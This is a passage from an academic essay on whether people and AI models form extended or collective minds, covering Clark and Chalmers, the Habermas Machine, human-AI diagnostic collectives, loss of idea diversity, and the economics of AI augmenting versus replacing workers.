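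A more radical way out is to drop the condition. Hernández-Orallo and Vold, in *AI Extenders*, define a cognitive extender as an external element, physical or virtual, that is coupled with a person to enable or improve cognition, "such that all – or more than – its positive effect is lost" when it is absent. The words "more than" cover people whose own skill has withered in the meantime. An AI extender is one that uses AI, and automatic acceptance appears nowhere in the definition. Writing A for the person and E for the system, Hernández-Orallo and Vold distinguish three arrangements:

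- A[E], a person who thinks with E as part of her own resources
- A + E, two parties that collaborate
- A ← E, a person whom E replaces

Translation can take more than one of these forms. Someone who feeds a whole novel into translation software and accepts the output has outsourced the job. Someone who uses the software every day, leaves the easy sentences to it, knows where it tends to fail and corrects its mistakes is a case of A[E]. Here, correcting the machine counts in favour of extension. Hernández-Orallo and Vold also expect this pair to translate much better than either could alone, but that is premise 3, which their example only illustrates.

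Their definition is weak because it relies on the word "coupled" to exclude ordinary tools such as a desk lamp, yet they treat coupling as a matter of degree. A reader also loses the whole benefit of a lamp when someone takes it away. They have removed the conflict with checking, but they don't say exactly where outsourcing begins. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) reads their examples as distributed cognition instead of extended minds. This changes little, because the examples are interesting for how the user works differently, whether or not the software is part of the user's mind.

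### Finishing someone else's sentence

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, think that theories built on passive examples like Otto's notebook, which can't suggest what to write in it, miss what is new about generative AI. They imagine a conference speaker who calls the philosopher Gilles Deleuze inspiring but can't find the word to criticize his writing. A colleague offers "abstruse", and the speaker uses the word to express her own opinion, then carries on.

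They call this kind of process "midtended", between intended and extended. A generative system's contributions become part of how a person intentionally makes something, while she keeps some sense of being its author. They don't credit the model with intentions of its own. Its output reflects human purposes because developers trained it on things people made on purpose. In this respect they compare it to a road sign, which serves the planners' purposes without understanding them, though a model can also produce new signs.

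The definition comes with two scales, width and depth. Width is how much the system takes into account, from the last word typed to everything the person has ever written or read. Depth is how finely the person's and the system's contributions interlock. At the shallow end, they exchange finished products or whole sentences and paragraphs, which Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo class as conversation. Asking for a picture and receiving one seconds later is an example. Midtended cognition starts deeper, where the system offers a word while the person is still forming the sentence. At the deepest end, devices would intervene at the level of neurons, which Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo are glad is not yet possible.

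The depth scale is the most useful part of the account because it can be applied using a record of who typed what. The sense of authorship is less dependable. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo acknowledge that people may adopt a suggestion out of laziness, or from fear that their own wording is worse. They also describe a diner whose smart glasses whisper the name of a wine brand that has paid for promotion, just as she hesitates over her order. She may feel that she wanted that wine, and might even have picked it unaided, but she can't tell from the feeling whose purposes shaped the choice.

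### Coupling is not constitution

All these accounts face an objection from Adams and Aizawa, who argue that being coupled to a thinker doesn't make something part of the thinker's mind. A pencil coupled to a mathematician doesn't think that 2 + 2 = 4, and nerve cells aren't part of the muscles they activate. In the same way, constant and trusting use of a notebook doesn't make the notebook part of anyone's memory. Adams and Aizawa hold that whether something is cognitive depends on the kind of process that goes on inside it. They propose that cognition must involve content that doesn't get its meaning from convention. The word "dog" means dog because English speakers use it that way, but a thought about a dog has its meaning without anyone having to agree on it.

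They also argue, on empirical grounds, that brains process information on different principles from the devices people use. Their evidence is that brains can handle language, recognise faces in varied conditions and drive cars, which phones and computers could not do at the time. Computers now do all three, so these abilities no longer show that the underlying processes differ, though they may still differ greatly.

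The point about meaning has held up better, and it creates a problem for the collective intelligence framing. If a model's words mean something only because of the people whose writing it learned from, as a proponent might argue in support of premise 1, then by Adams and Aizawa's standard the model's share of the work isn't cognition. The more a proponent emphasizes the human sources of the model's competence, the harder it is to claim that the model is literally part of the user's mind.

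The usual reply is that Clark and Chalmers never argued from coupling alone. They argued that the notebook plays the same role for Otto as memory does for Inga. In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed (not Fred) Adams and Maher accept this defence but think there is a good question behind the objection, about when cognition does spread across a coupled system. They answer that it does so only if the system as a whole takes responsibility for its "semantic activity", or how it handles meaning. If they are right, someone who reads a draft and objects, "That isn't what I meant", is helping to make the system a thinking one, and here too, checking counts in favour of premise 2.

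However, parity may not support the claim that the mind extends. According to *There is no Argument that the Mind Extends*, a second parity principle, which keeps the mind inside the head, is just as available, and choosing between the two already decides whether the mind extends. The example of Otto and Inga can't settle that choice. Proponents of the framing would do better not to base premise 2 on parity. They need only say that the back-and-forth between person and model explains the result, and Adams and Aizawa, who accept that coupling is real, could agree.

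### Who consults whom

Even when a person and a model are really coupled, it remains unclear which is the thinker and which is the resource. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) encountered this problem in *ChatGPT, extended* when they asked whether a language model could have an extended mind of its own. They put 58 of Clark's publications, nearly a million words, into a searchable database. An app found the passages closest in meaning to a user's question and added them to the prompt for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. The resulting system, named Digital Andy, could explain Clark's vocabulary and answer questions about his cat.

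They considered two reasons to deny that the database was part of the model's mind. One was that training had already given the model a good deal of information about Clark, since it answered some questions well without the database. They did not think this was a strong objection. A person who could multiply 777 by 999 in her head may still use pen and paper, and her ability to do without them doesn't change how they help her. Similarly, an applicant may get the same help with a letter whether or not she could have written it unaided.

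The more important reason was that Digital Andy never looked anything up itself, as Otto does when he opens his notebook. The app searched and passed the results to the model. Smart and colleagues therefore reached a negative verdict, though they note in a footnote that the three of them disagree about how important this reason is and that the views are the lead author's. They add that one could just as well treat the model as part of the app's extended system, and that the objection does not apply to newer models, which decide for themselves when to search.

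The same question now applies to people, because an agent can consult a person while it works. For example, an agent that has worked all night on an application may stop at six in the morning to ask the applicant for a code from her phone.

### Four cases

The accounts disagree about ordinary uses of a model. The table applies each of them to four.

| Case | Clark and Chalmers's conditions | AI extender | Midtended cognition | Distributed cognition |
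|---|---|---|---|---|
| A writer revises a letter line by line with a model | No, because she checks what it offers | Yes | Only where it supplies words mid-sentence | Yes |
| A student hands in a model's answer untouched | No, although he accepts it without checking | No, he has outsourced the task | No, he received a finished product | Yes |
| A doctor asks a model to confirm a diagnosis | No, because she weighs its opinion | Doubtful, if she consults it once | No, they exchange whole judgments | Yes |
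| An agent works overnight on one instruction | No, its choices were never her stored beliefs | No, because it is autonomous | No | Yes |

The writer asks for a tighter opening, rejects the first version, and keeps one verb from the second. In the process she notices that she has buried her best experience in the last paragraph, and this changes her next request. Like the Tetris players, she tries a move to see whether it fits. If anything here counts as joint thinking, this exchange does, so her failure to meet the acceptance condition suggests a problem with the condition.

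The student fully meets that condition. But acceptance mattered in Otto's case because the notebook then guided what he did. If a teacher asks this student what his second paragraph argues, he may have no idea. Calling the essay's claims his beliefs would explain nothing he says or does afterwards, which by Clark and Chalmers's standard is a good reason not to call them beliefs.

In the doctor's case, much depends on the order of events. Suppose she examines the patient, diagnoses pneumonia and then asks the model, which gives the same diagnosis. This is A + E, a second opinion, and the agreement is useful to the extent that she and the model would not make the same mistake. If she reads the model's answer first and then looks for signs that fit, her confirmation may add very little, although the patient's file could look identical. Whether she is responsible for the result is a separate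 question. Telakivi and colleagues distinguish whether a tool is part of someone's cognition from whether it is part of the agent who acts. The second question depends on factors such as control and manipulation. A hospital can therefore ask whether she was in control of the decision without first establishing whether the model was part of her mind.

Hernández-Orallo and Vold count something as an extension of a person's mind only if it lacks autonomy, so the overnight agent falls outside their definition. Clark and Chalmers are more permissive, and allow that a secretary or an accountant might embody some of a person's beliefs. An agent could hold the applicant's employment dates in the same way. But the overnight agent also chose the employers, decided which of her jobs to emphasise and changed its approach after two rejections. She was asleep and had no view on these decisions when it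 made them.

### When the joint description adds nothing

The answer in the last column of the table is yes four times, so the description doesn't distinguish the careful writer from the absent student. *Offloading Cognition onto Cognitive Technology* (2008) objects more generally that one can define cognition as widely or as narrowly as one likes. It also ridicules the idea that a mental state could extend beyond the brain, comparing it to a migraine distributed across the US government. Clark and Chalmers can answer the migraine comparison, since they never claimed that conscious experience extends. They answer the charge of arbitrariness by arguing that the wider view changes how scientists investigate. For example, someone who studied only what went on in the players' heads would have missed why they kept turning the shapes.

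By that answer, describing a person and a model as one system is informative when studying either alone would miss something that explains the result. A rough test is to swap the person. If a classmate also pasted in the student's question and handed in what came back, the essay would be much the same. If another applicant with the same work history started from the writer's first draft, the letter would probably be quite different after twenty exchanges. Researchers can use distributed cognition to describe this difference if they trace who did what and who caught which errors, as Hutchins did, rather than merely declare that a system exists.

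The swap must hold the facts about the person fixed. Forty letters for a nurse will differ from forty for a welder no matter what each did that night, because their histories differ, and a history is information the agent used, not thinking the applicant contributed. With those facts fixed, the overnight applicant contributed only one instruction. That instruction can still matter a great deal, because it set the goal, and a badly chosen goal spoils all forty letters. But to explain why letter seventeen stressed her night shifts, one has to look at what the agent did.

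Her role changes if she reads ten of the letters at breakfast, finds that they oversell her management experience, and rewrites the instruction before the next batch goes out. The second night's letters then depend on both what she noticed and what the agent does, so describing the two as one system again helps explain the result. Premise 2 is true of generative AI to the extent that people use it this way. The software's design affects how often they do, because an agent that sends every letter before morning gives her no chance to correct the instruction in time.

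## Groups of people and models as collective intelligence

The applicant who reads ten letters at breakfast and corrects her agent forms a system of two with it, but "collective intelligence" usually refers to larger groups. To extend premise 2 to these groups, a proponent has to show that people and models can make the whole group more capable by working together. That requires a measure of group capability, and psychologists have been arguing about one such measure since 2010.

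### Measuring the intelligence of a group

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying quantities that explain many correlated scores, usually finds one general factor that accounts for 30 to 50 per cent of the variation in people's scores. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues looked for the same pattern in groups in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010). They assigned 699 people to 192 groups of two to five and gave each group tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgments and bargaining over limited resources. One factor, which they called c, accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in groups' scores in the first study and 44 per cent in the second. In the first study, a group's c predicted how well it then played checkers against a computer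 (a correlation of 0.52, where 1 would be a perfect match), but its members' average intelligence did not.

Groups of clever people had only slightly higher c, with a correlation of 0.15. Members' skill at reading emotions from photographs of eyes correlated more strongly with c (0.26), and c was lower in groups where a few people did most of the talking. If this is right, a manager could make a team more intelligent by changing how it runs meetings.

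The collective intelligence factor, c, is disputed. Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six samples and found that c explained little of the variation on many of the tasks. They also suspected that some participants had barely tried, which would inflate the correlations between tasks because groups that make no effort do badly on all of them. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*. In studies by Bates and Gupta, cited in *High-performing teams*, the members' average IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups, which would make c little more than a measure of individual intelligence.

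*g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) pooled results from 857 groups and found a correlation of 0.26 between c and performance on a separate task, half the figure originally reported for checkers. More worryingly, all the attempts by Woolley and her collaborators to reproduce the factor had succeeded, while all the attempts by independent researchers had partly or completely failed. One of those failures is especially relevant to groups that include chatbots. *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups* found no general factor in groups that communicated through a text-based online tool, and concluded that c reflects an ability to work well face to face. However, Woolley's collaborators have found the factor in groups that used text chat. The most recent synthesis, *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025), covers 1,356 groups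 and favours a hierarchy in which collective memory, attention and reasoning are separate factors. Its dataset is larger, but because Woolley is a coauthor, it doesn't settle whether independent teams can find the same thing.

Even if c is real, it measures something narrower than its name suggests, because it compares groups with other groups. A committee could do better than other committees at every task and still do worse than its best member would have done alone. A high c therefore would not show that the committee is collectively intelligent in the sense of outperforming its members, which can only be tested by comparing the committee with them directly.

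### How shared advice can make a group worse

The simplest group judgment is an average of several guesses, and here the comparison is exact. An identity that the social scientist Scott Page made well known states that

squared error of the group average = average squared individual error − diversity

or, for guesses g₁ to gₙ with average ḡ and a true value t,

(ḡ − t)² = (1/n) Σ (gᵢ − t)² − (1/n) Σ (gᵢ − ḡ)²

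Diversity here is the average squared distance of the guesses from their average. Multiplying out the squares shows that the identity holds for any numbers. A group can therefore be accurate because its members are accurate or because they are wrong in different directions.

Suppose three recruiters guess how many people will apply for a job that gets 100 applicants. They guess 80, 110 and 125, so their squared errors are 400, 100 and 625, an average of 375. The diversity of their guesses, measured as the average squared distance from their mean of 105, is 350, and the group's squared error is only 25. Now suppose all three ask the same chatbot before answering, and it suggests 110. The first recruiter now guesses 108, the second stays at 110, and the third guesses 112. Two guesses are much better and none is worse, so the average individual squared error falls to about 103. But diversity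 falls to about 3, and the group's squared error rises to 100.

| What the recruiters do | Guesses | Average individual error | Diversity | Group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess alone | 80, 110, 125 | 375 | 350 | 25 |
| First ask a model that says 110 | 108, 110, 112 | 103 | 3 | 100 |
| First ask a model that says 102 | 99.8, 102.8, 104.3 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Guess alone, then add the model's 110 as a fourth guess | 80, 110, 125, 110 | 306 | 267 | 39 |

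The third row shows why a loss of diversity isn't always bad. If everyone moves nine-tenths of the way towards one model's answer, the group becomes roughly as accurate as the model. This makes the group less accurate if it was better than the model, as in the second row, but more accurate if the model was better. The second case will become more common as models become more reliable, although a group that follows one model closely will also repeat its remaining mistakes.

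The fourth row is a compromise for people who don't know which case they are in. The recruiters write down their own guesses first, and the model counts as one more member of the group. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues for combining independent judgments in this way instead of giving people the AI's advice. One dataset it analyses comes from 21 endoscopists who diagnosed 504 filmed bowel lesions, first without advice from an AI system and then, at least two weeks later, with it. Researchers can therefore combine the doctors' unaided diagnoses with the AI's and compare the result with the diagnoses the doctors made after seeing the advice.

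### Generative Collective Intelligence

Page also co-wrote a proposal for designing such groups, *Amplifying Human Creativity and Problem Solving with AI Through Generative Collective Intelligence* (Kehler, Page and colleagues, 2025). It adopts Farrell and colleagues' description of AI as a cultural and social technology, and gives AI two roles. As a participant, AI contributes ideas and calculations like any other member. As an organiser, it collects the members' contributions, chooses which ideas each person reviews, and hides who wrote them so that people judge an idea without knowing whether it came from the boss. This should help if Woolley is right that groups do worse when a few people dominate. The organiser can also search for promising combinations of people, of which there are too many for a chairperson to consider. A group of twenty, for example, contains 1,140 possible trios.

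The organiser learns what the group thinks from pairwise comparisons, because people often find it easier to say which of two things they prefer than to give each a number. In an example from Kehler and colleagues, ten people compare three shapes for a spatula handle. Seven prefer A to B, six prefer A to C, and eight prefer B to C. The method gives the shapes scores a, b and c that add up to 1, and assumes that a person picks A over B with probability a/(a + b). Kehler and colleagues present this as an illustration of the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 law of comparative judgment, but acknowledge in a footnote that it is formally the closely related Bradley-Terry method.

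The best-fitting scores are the ones that make each shape's expected number of wins equal its actual number. A won 7 + 6 = 13 of its 20 comparisons, B won 3 + 8 = 11, and C won 4 + 2 = 6, so

10·a/(a + b) + 10·a/(a + c) = 13

10·b/(a + b) + 10·b/(b + c) = 11

10·c/(a + c) + 10·c/(b + c) = 6

The solution is about 0.47 for A, 0.355 for B and 0.175 for C, which the paper rounds to 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15. Unlike the ranking alone, the scores show that B is closer to A than to C.

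The scores also lose some information. From them, the formula predicts that 57 per cent of people prefer A to B, 73 per cent A to C, and 67 per cent B to C. The real figures were 70, 60 and 80. Every prediction is off by about 13 points because the ten people's preferences don't fit on a single scale: B beats C more easily than A does, even though A beats B. With ten people this could be chance. It could also mean that C has a feature that people miss in A but not in B, perhaps a better grip for wet hands, which a designer would want to know about. Like a price, the scores are a lossy summary, so the group still needs to discuss its reasons.

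The second principle, minimum regret, guides the choice between familiar and untested ideas. Regret is the difference between what a choice yields and what the best available choice would have yielded, and the rule picks the option with the smallest worst-case regret. Suppose the familiar handle is worth 5, and a new material is worth 9 if it works and 2 if it fails. Staying with the familiar handle risks a regret of 4, and trying the new material risks a regret of 3, so the rule favours the new material. Group members can also learn from one another's experiments. Kehler and colleagues compare this to a beehive, where a few bees try a newly found flower bed and others follow as more of them come back excited. This kind of learning works only if some members will try something the others would not, which is less likely when they have all asked the same chatbot for ideas.

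The evidence for Generative Collective Intelligence as a whole is thin. The paper describes one real case, in which the 90_10 Institute brought drug companies, insurers, patient groups and governments together to redesign biotechnology for public benefit. A privacy agreement prevents Kehler and colleagues from giving details. They report that the group came up with the idea of treating health care as an asset instead of an expense, which they call a potential breakthrough. They don't compare the group with one that worked without the system. Kehler is chief scientist of CrowdSmart, which sells a platform for the method, and the paper's examples use its technology.

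Qadir and Khan (2026), in *From Individual Prompts to Collective Intelligence*, tried the approach with 140 engineering students in two courses. The students first worked in groups to generate and sort questions about internet ethics, then consulted AI to find further perspectives and criticise their analysis. They valued the combination and thought group work led to deeper understanding than AI alone. The data come from surveys and classroom observation, so they are better evidence of what students liked than of how much they learned.

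### A machine that drafts common ground

There is much stronger evidence for the organiser's role in political discussion. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, with 5,734 people in Britain. In each group, usually of five, people privately wrote short opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule used these predictions to pick the winners. The participants then ranked the winning statements themselves and criticised the top one in writing, and the system produced revised versions.

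To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. They trained the mediators and promised them a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The margin is modest, and the mediators were not professionals. The machine wrote its statements in seconds, while people needed several minutes.

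The discussions also changed people's views. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so an even split scores 0 and unanimity scores 100. Agreement rose by about eight points on average after discussions mediated by the machine, but didn't change when people only read and rated one another's opinions. In an exploratory analysis, views converged in a similar way when the human mediator's statement had won, so the gain may come from good mediation in general. In that case, the machine's advantage is speed and low cost, which could still make mediation available to groups that would otherwise never have it.

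A group can agree without being accurate. The recruiters who consulted one chatbot also ended up agreeing. A question of values may have no true answer to measure the group against, and then we have to ask whether agreement is worth pursuing at all. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), one critic, Volpe, uses Habermas's own theory to argue that deliberation should not aim at consensus. Another, Palomo Hernández, argues that choosing what to optimise already assumes a view of what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues reply in part that people can endorse a statement as a fair record of a continuing disagreement.

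Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human ones, which suggests that it didn't win by being too vague to object to. It also didn't simply side with the majority. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after the criticisms, according to an analysis of the text. A more serious problem is that the system doesn't check facts, so it can turn a shared mistake into a well-written consensus. Another possible problem, raised in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, is that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English, which would amount to miscounting their votes in the simulated election.

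Still, the Habermas Machine is about the best example of premise 2. The participants supply the opinions, criticise the draft and choose between the results. If five other people took their place, the statement would change because of what those people thought.

### Doctors and models that make different mistakes

Medical diagnosis usually has a right answer, so researchers can check whether a mixed group of people and models is more accurate than its parts. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 written cases from an online platform where physicians practise diagnosis. The physicians had given 40,762 answers, each containing one or more ranked diagnoses. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, listed the five most likely diagnoses for each of the same cases.

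Zöller and colleagues combined the doctors' and models' ranked lists by giving each diagnosis one point for first place, half a point for second, a third for third and so on. They multiplied these points by a weight for how accurate the list's source had been on other cases. With equal weights, pneumonia in first place on one list and third on another would earn 1⅓ points and beat asthma in first place on a single list. Before scoring, the software matched all the answers to a standard medical vocabulary, so that different words for the same disease counted as one diagnosis.

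Four of the five models did better than the average physician. The combined list of all five beat 85 per cent of the physicians, yet adding a single physician improved it further, because doctors and models tended to miss different diagnoses. Depending on the model, the correct diagnosis was missing from its list in 34 to 54 per cent of cases, and in 30 to 38 per cent of those an individual physician had listed it. The models agreed with one another more than with the doctors, especially when they were wrong. As in Page's identity, a less accurate member can improve the group if her mistakes are different enough, although here the group combines ranked lists instead of averaging numbers.

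The doctors in these groups answered alone, and the researchers combined the answers afterwards, so doctors and models could not lead each other to abandon a correct diagnosis. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that some doctors abandon a correct diagnosis for a wrong one when they see a model's suggestion. The study by Zöller and colleagues therefore supports mixed groups that collect independent answers, but provides less evidence about doctors who chat with a model while they think. Its cases were written exercises chosen partly for their teaching value, and the researchers regard the measured improvement as an upper limit on what to expect in clinics. Two of the study's authors cofounded the platform and have a financial interest in it.

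The results also suggest that doctors will contribute less as models improve, since adding physicians helped the weakest model most and the strongest least. The five models date from 2023 and 2024, and better models leave fewer misses for doctors to catch. How much doctors still add depends on whether they would recognise the cases that current models get wrong.

### Similar ideas and narrower research

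Diversity matters even more when a group is looking for new ideas. A company that wants one good toy benefits from collecting very different proposals because it can ignore the bad ones. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a reanalysis of experiments in which people came up with ideas with or without ChatGPT. The sets of ideas produced with ChatGPT were consistently less diverse. In the most extreme case, a toy design task, all of the ideas produced without ChatGPT were unique, meaning that no other idea in the set closely resembled them, but only 6 per cent of those produced with it were. A designer who sees only her own screen can't notice this loss of diversity. She may have a better idea than she would have had alone without knowing that it is nearly the same as her colleague's.

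AI may be helping individual scientists while narrowing the range of topics that science covers. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) analysed 41.3 million natural science papers published since 1980, using a language model to identify the roughly 311,000 that used AI methods. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and became research project leaders 1.37 years earlier. Hao and colleagues measured breadth by placing each paper in a space where papers on similar topics lie close together, then comparing how much of that space equal-sized samples of AI and non-AI papers covered. The AI papers covered 4.63 per cent less, and they led to 22 per cent less engagement between scientists in follow-up work. AI research was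 concentrated in areas that already had plenty of data.

The two findings are about different technologies. Most of the scientific papers used older kinds of machine learning, such as programs that classify images, and Hao and colleagues call their results for generative AI preliminary. A classifier makes some questions much easier to answer than others, and scientists move towards those. Generative AI could narrow research in the same way, and also by suggesting the same hypothesis to thousands of people, which a classifier doesn't do.

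The 4.63 per cent figure shows that AI papers are more concentrated than other papers, but it does not by itself show that science has become narrower. AI papers made up only 0.75 per cent of the total, and a new cluster of work reduces work on other topics only if it draws people or money from them. That is plausible, given how much using AI seems to help a career, but it needs separate evidence.

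In both cases, a person's reasons for using AI don't account for the harm to the group. Each recruiter was right to consult the chatbot if she wanted to improve her own guess. The group could avoid this harm by asking for independent guesses first, or by assigning members different models and sources, but someone has to organise this. Using different models may help less than hoped, since the models in the diagnosis study often made the same mistakes.

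### Collectives without people

Models can also form groups by themselves. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas argue that future intelligence will grow "like a city" and not as one enormous mind. They begin with what happens inside a single model. In earlier work with other colleagues, Evans and Agüera y Arcas found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 work through hard problems in something like a conversation, in which different voices argue, question and check one another. This pattern appeared during training even though developers rewarded only correct answers, and strengthening it made the models more accurate.

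Evans and colleagues then describe agents that copy themselves, give each copy part of a problem and combine the results, with copies that get stuck starting their own groups. They regard Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as an early glimpse of such societies. *Autoreflection* (2026) points out that some apparent agents on such platforms may be people, but it also cites an analysis by the researcher Ning Li that found real activity by tens of thousands of agents.

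Whether several voices in one model deserve the name "society" depends on what they add. If one voice catches another's errors, they do part of what a good committee does. But all the voices use the same weights and probably share many blind spots. Even models from different companies shared many in the diagnosis study. For now, these shared blind spots may be the best practical argument for keeping people in the group. That argument depends on people and models still making different errors, so it could weaken for some tasks and persist for others.

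A collective made only of models can be intelligent by the standards that researchers apply to human groups. The five models in the diagnosis study were a small example. On the study's broadest measure, they included the correct diagnosis in their top five more often together than any of them did alone. Their abilities came largely from human writing, so premise 1 would apply to them too, but no person did any of the diagnosing. A hospital could use such a group to advise its doctors or to manage with fewer of them, and the word "collective" fits both uses equally well. The AI research teams that Hao and colleagues studied had about 19 per cent fewer members than other teams, and about 31 per cent fewer junior scientists.

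People can also leave a group gradually. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that systems like the Habermas Machine still require participants to read, write and return as the discussion develops, and proposes AI representatives that deliberate on their behalf. A citizen who instructs her representative carefully, reads its arguments and corrects it would still be taking part. If she sets it up once and never looks again, she is much like the applicant whose agent works overnight, except that the other participants may also have left the discussion to their representatives.

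Evans and colleagues write that "humans remain in the loop", with people and agents filling different roles in shared institutions. This is better read as a recommendation than a prediction, because agents could copy themselves and divide up work without a person involved. They expect hundreds of billions of agents to interact with eight billion people. In one of their examples, an AI system at a labour department audits the algorithm that a company uses for hiring. That might protect job applicants better than overworked inspectors can, even if it doesn't help any inspector or recruiter think better.

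## What it means to augment rather than replace

An AI system that audits hiring algorithms may do an inspector's work and so help a job applicant get a fair hearing. Whether it augments or replaces people depends on which people and which work we consider. Premises 3 and 4 both rely on this distinction, but writers on AI draw it at several levels and sometimes move between them without noticing.

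### Six levels

| Level | Replacement | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Step: one move within a task, such as finding a date in a letter | The machine makes the move | The person makes it with better information |
| Task: a piece of work with its own result, such as a shortlist | The machine produces the result | The person produces a better or quicker result with the machine |
| Job: the tasks that an employer pays one person to do | The employer abolishes the post | The person in the post gets more or better work done |
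| Worker: one person, in whatever job | She loses work and finds nothing as good | She can do more, or earns more |
| Occupation: everyone who does that kind of job | Demand for them falls | Demand for them rises |
| Society | People in general lose work, income or influence | People in general can do more of what they value |

Suppose an employer buys a model that summarises cover letters, and a recruiter uses the summaries to decide whom to interview. The model has replaced her at one step, since she no longer reads the letters, but it has augmented her at the task if she now picks better candidates or picks them faster. Her job may improve if she spends the saved hours on interviews, while a junior colleague who was employed only to do first readings loses his job. The vendor can then truthfully advertise that the product augments recruiters, even though it replaced him. The effect on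 recruiters as an occupation depends on how much demand for recruiting grows once it costs less.

Results at one level, such as tasks, don't carry over to the next, such as jobs. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) models when an organisation will hand work to AI. It leaves out how tasks combine into jobs and how workers move between occupations, so it can't be used to predict how many people will lose their jobs.

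Researchers also define "automation" and "augmentation" in different ways. In *Artificial Intelligence and Management*, Raisch and Krakowski (2021) define automation as a machine taking over a task, and augmentation as people working closely with a machine to perform it. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), which classifies tasks country by country, counts help as augmentation only if it also reduces the human labour that a substantial part of the task requires. By that rule, a tool that cut the recruiter's hours by a third would augment her, but one that helped her choose much better candidates in the same number of hours would not.

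### Complements, substitutes and the number of jobs

Economists usually talk about complements and substitutes instead. Two things are complements if a cheaper supply of one raises demand for the other, as cheap printers do for ink. They are substitutes if it lowers demand, as email did for postage stamps. How easily one input can stand in for another is a matter of degree, and *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) represents it with a standard formula:

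Y = [αA^ρ + (1 − α)H^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is output, A is the technology's contribution, H is human work, and α is the weight of the technology. A higher ρ makes substitution easier. If both inputs start at one unit with equal weights and A then doubles, an employer who wants the same output still needs 67 per cent of the original human work when ρ is −1, but only 18 per cent when ρ is 0.8.

But employers may want more output than before, because a cheaper product attracts customers. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, works out what this does to employment. Imagine 100 careers advisers who revise cover letters for a fee. Their wages are the only cost and don't change, and competition keeps the fee equal to the cost. A model then lets each adviser revise g times as many letters, so the fee falls to 1/g of its old level. Customers respond by buying g^e times as many revisions,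 where e is the price elasticity of demand, a measure of how strongly purchases respond to price. Since each adviser now handles g times as many letters, employment changes by the factor

g^e / g = g^(e − 1)

With g = 2, the fee halves. If e is 0.5, customers buy 1.41 times as many revisions, and the service needs only 71 advisers. If e is 1.5, they buy 2.83 times as many, and it needs 141. Employment stays the same when e is 1. In every case, an adviser still reads each letter and makes the final decisions. When e is 0.5, 29 people lose their jobs even though the machine has not fully taken over any task.

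The elasticity of demand can change as prices fall. In the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so employment grew. Bessen explains that people will pay a lot for their first set of clothes but buy curtains only when cloth is cheap. Once they have both, a further price cut sells little more cloth. American mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth had over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, and foreign trade accounted for some of the loss.

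Software still seems to be in the growing phase. In *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (2026), Bessen estimates that output per developer has grown by 6.0 per cent a year since 2022 and total output by about 9.3 per cent. Fortune (2026) doubts that lower prices would raise demand as much for legal memos and consulting presentations. How much demand would rise is the right question to ask of any occupation, and examining the AI software can't answer it.

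The formula also overstates how well workers would do in some real markets. If the advisers' employer has to pay for the model, the fee falls by less than half and fewer new customers come. A company without competitors may not lower the fee at all. Even if the number of advisers rises to 141, the original 100 might not keep their jobs, because the employer could replace them with cheaper beginners.

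### Automating one person's task can augment another

Critics of automation often urge developers to build tools that give people new capabilities instead of imitating human skills. They fear that imitation weakens workers' bargaining power, a danger Brynjolfsson (2022) calls the "Turing Trap". Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) reply in *The Turing Transformation* that automating a rare skill may greatly benefit everyone who lacks it.

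In their model, a job consists of two tasks, and output equals the smaller of the two amounts done, much as a shop can sell only as many pairs of shoes as it has left shoes. Only specialists do the first task well, whereas anyone can do the second. Each worker has two hours to spend and could earn w an hour elsewhere. Without AI, firms hire only specialists to do both tasks. AI then performs the first task at a cost of c per unit, and firms can hire anyone for the second, although dividing the job wastes a share β of the output. If workers are scarce enough to keep everything that remains, each earns

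2(1 − β)(1 − c)

One example has a specialist and two other workers, with w = 0.3, β = 0.3 and c = 0.4. Before AI, the specialist earns at most 1, and the others each earn 0.6 outside the industry. Afterwards, all three earn 0.84, so the specialist may lose as much as 0.16 while each of the others gains 0.24. In an earlier model by the economist Daron Acemoglu, every worker is a specialist, so with these numbers adopting the AI could only lower pay from its maximum. A specialist can lose even if no firm adopts the system, because her employer can threaten to adopt it.

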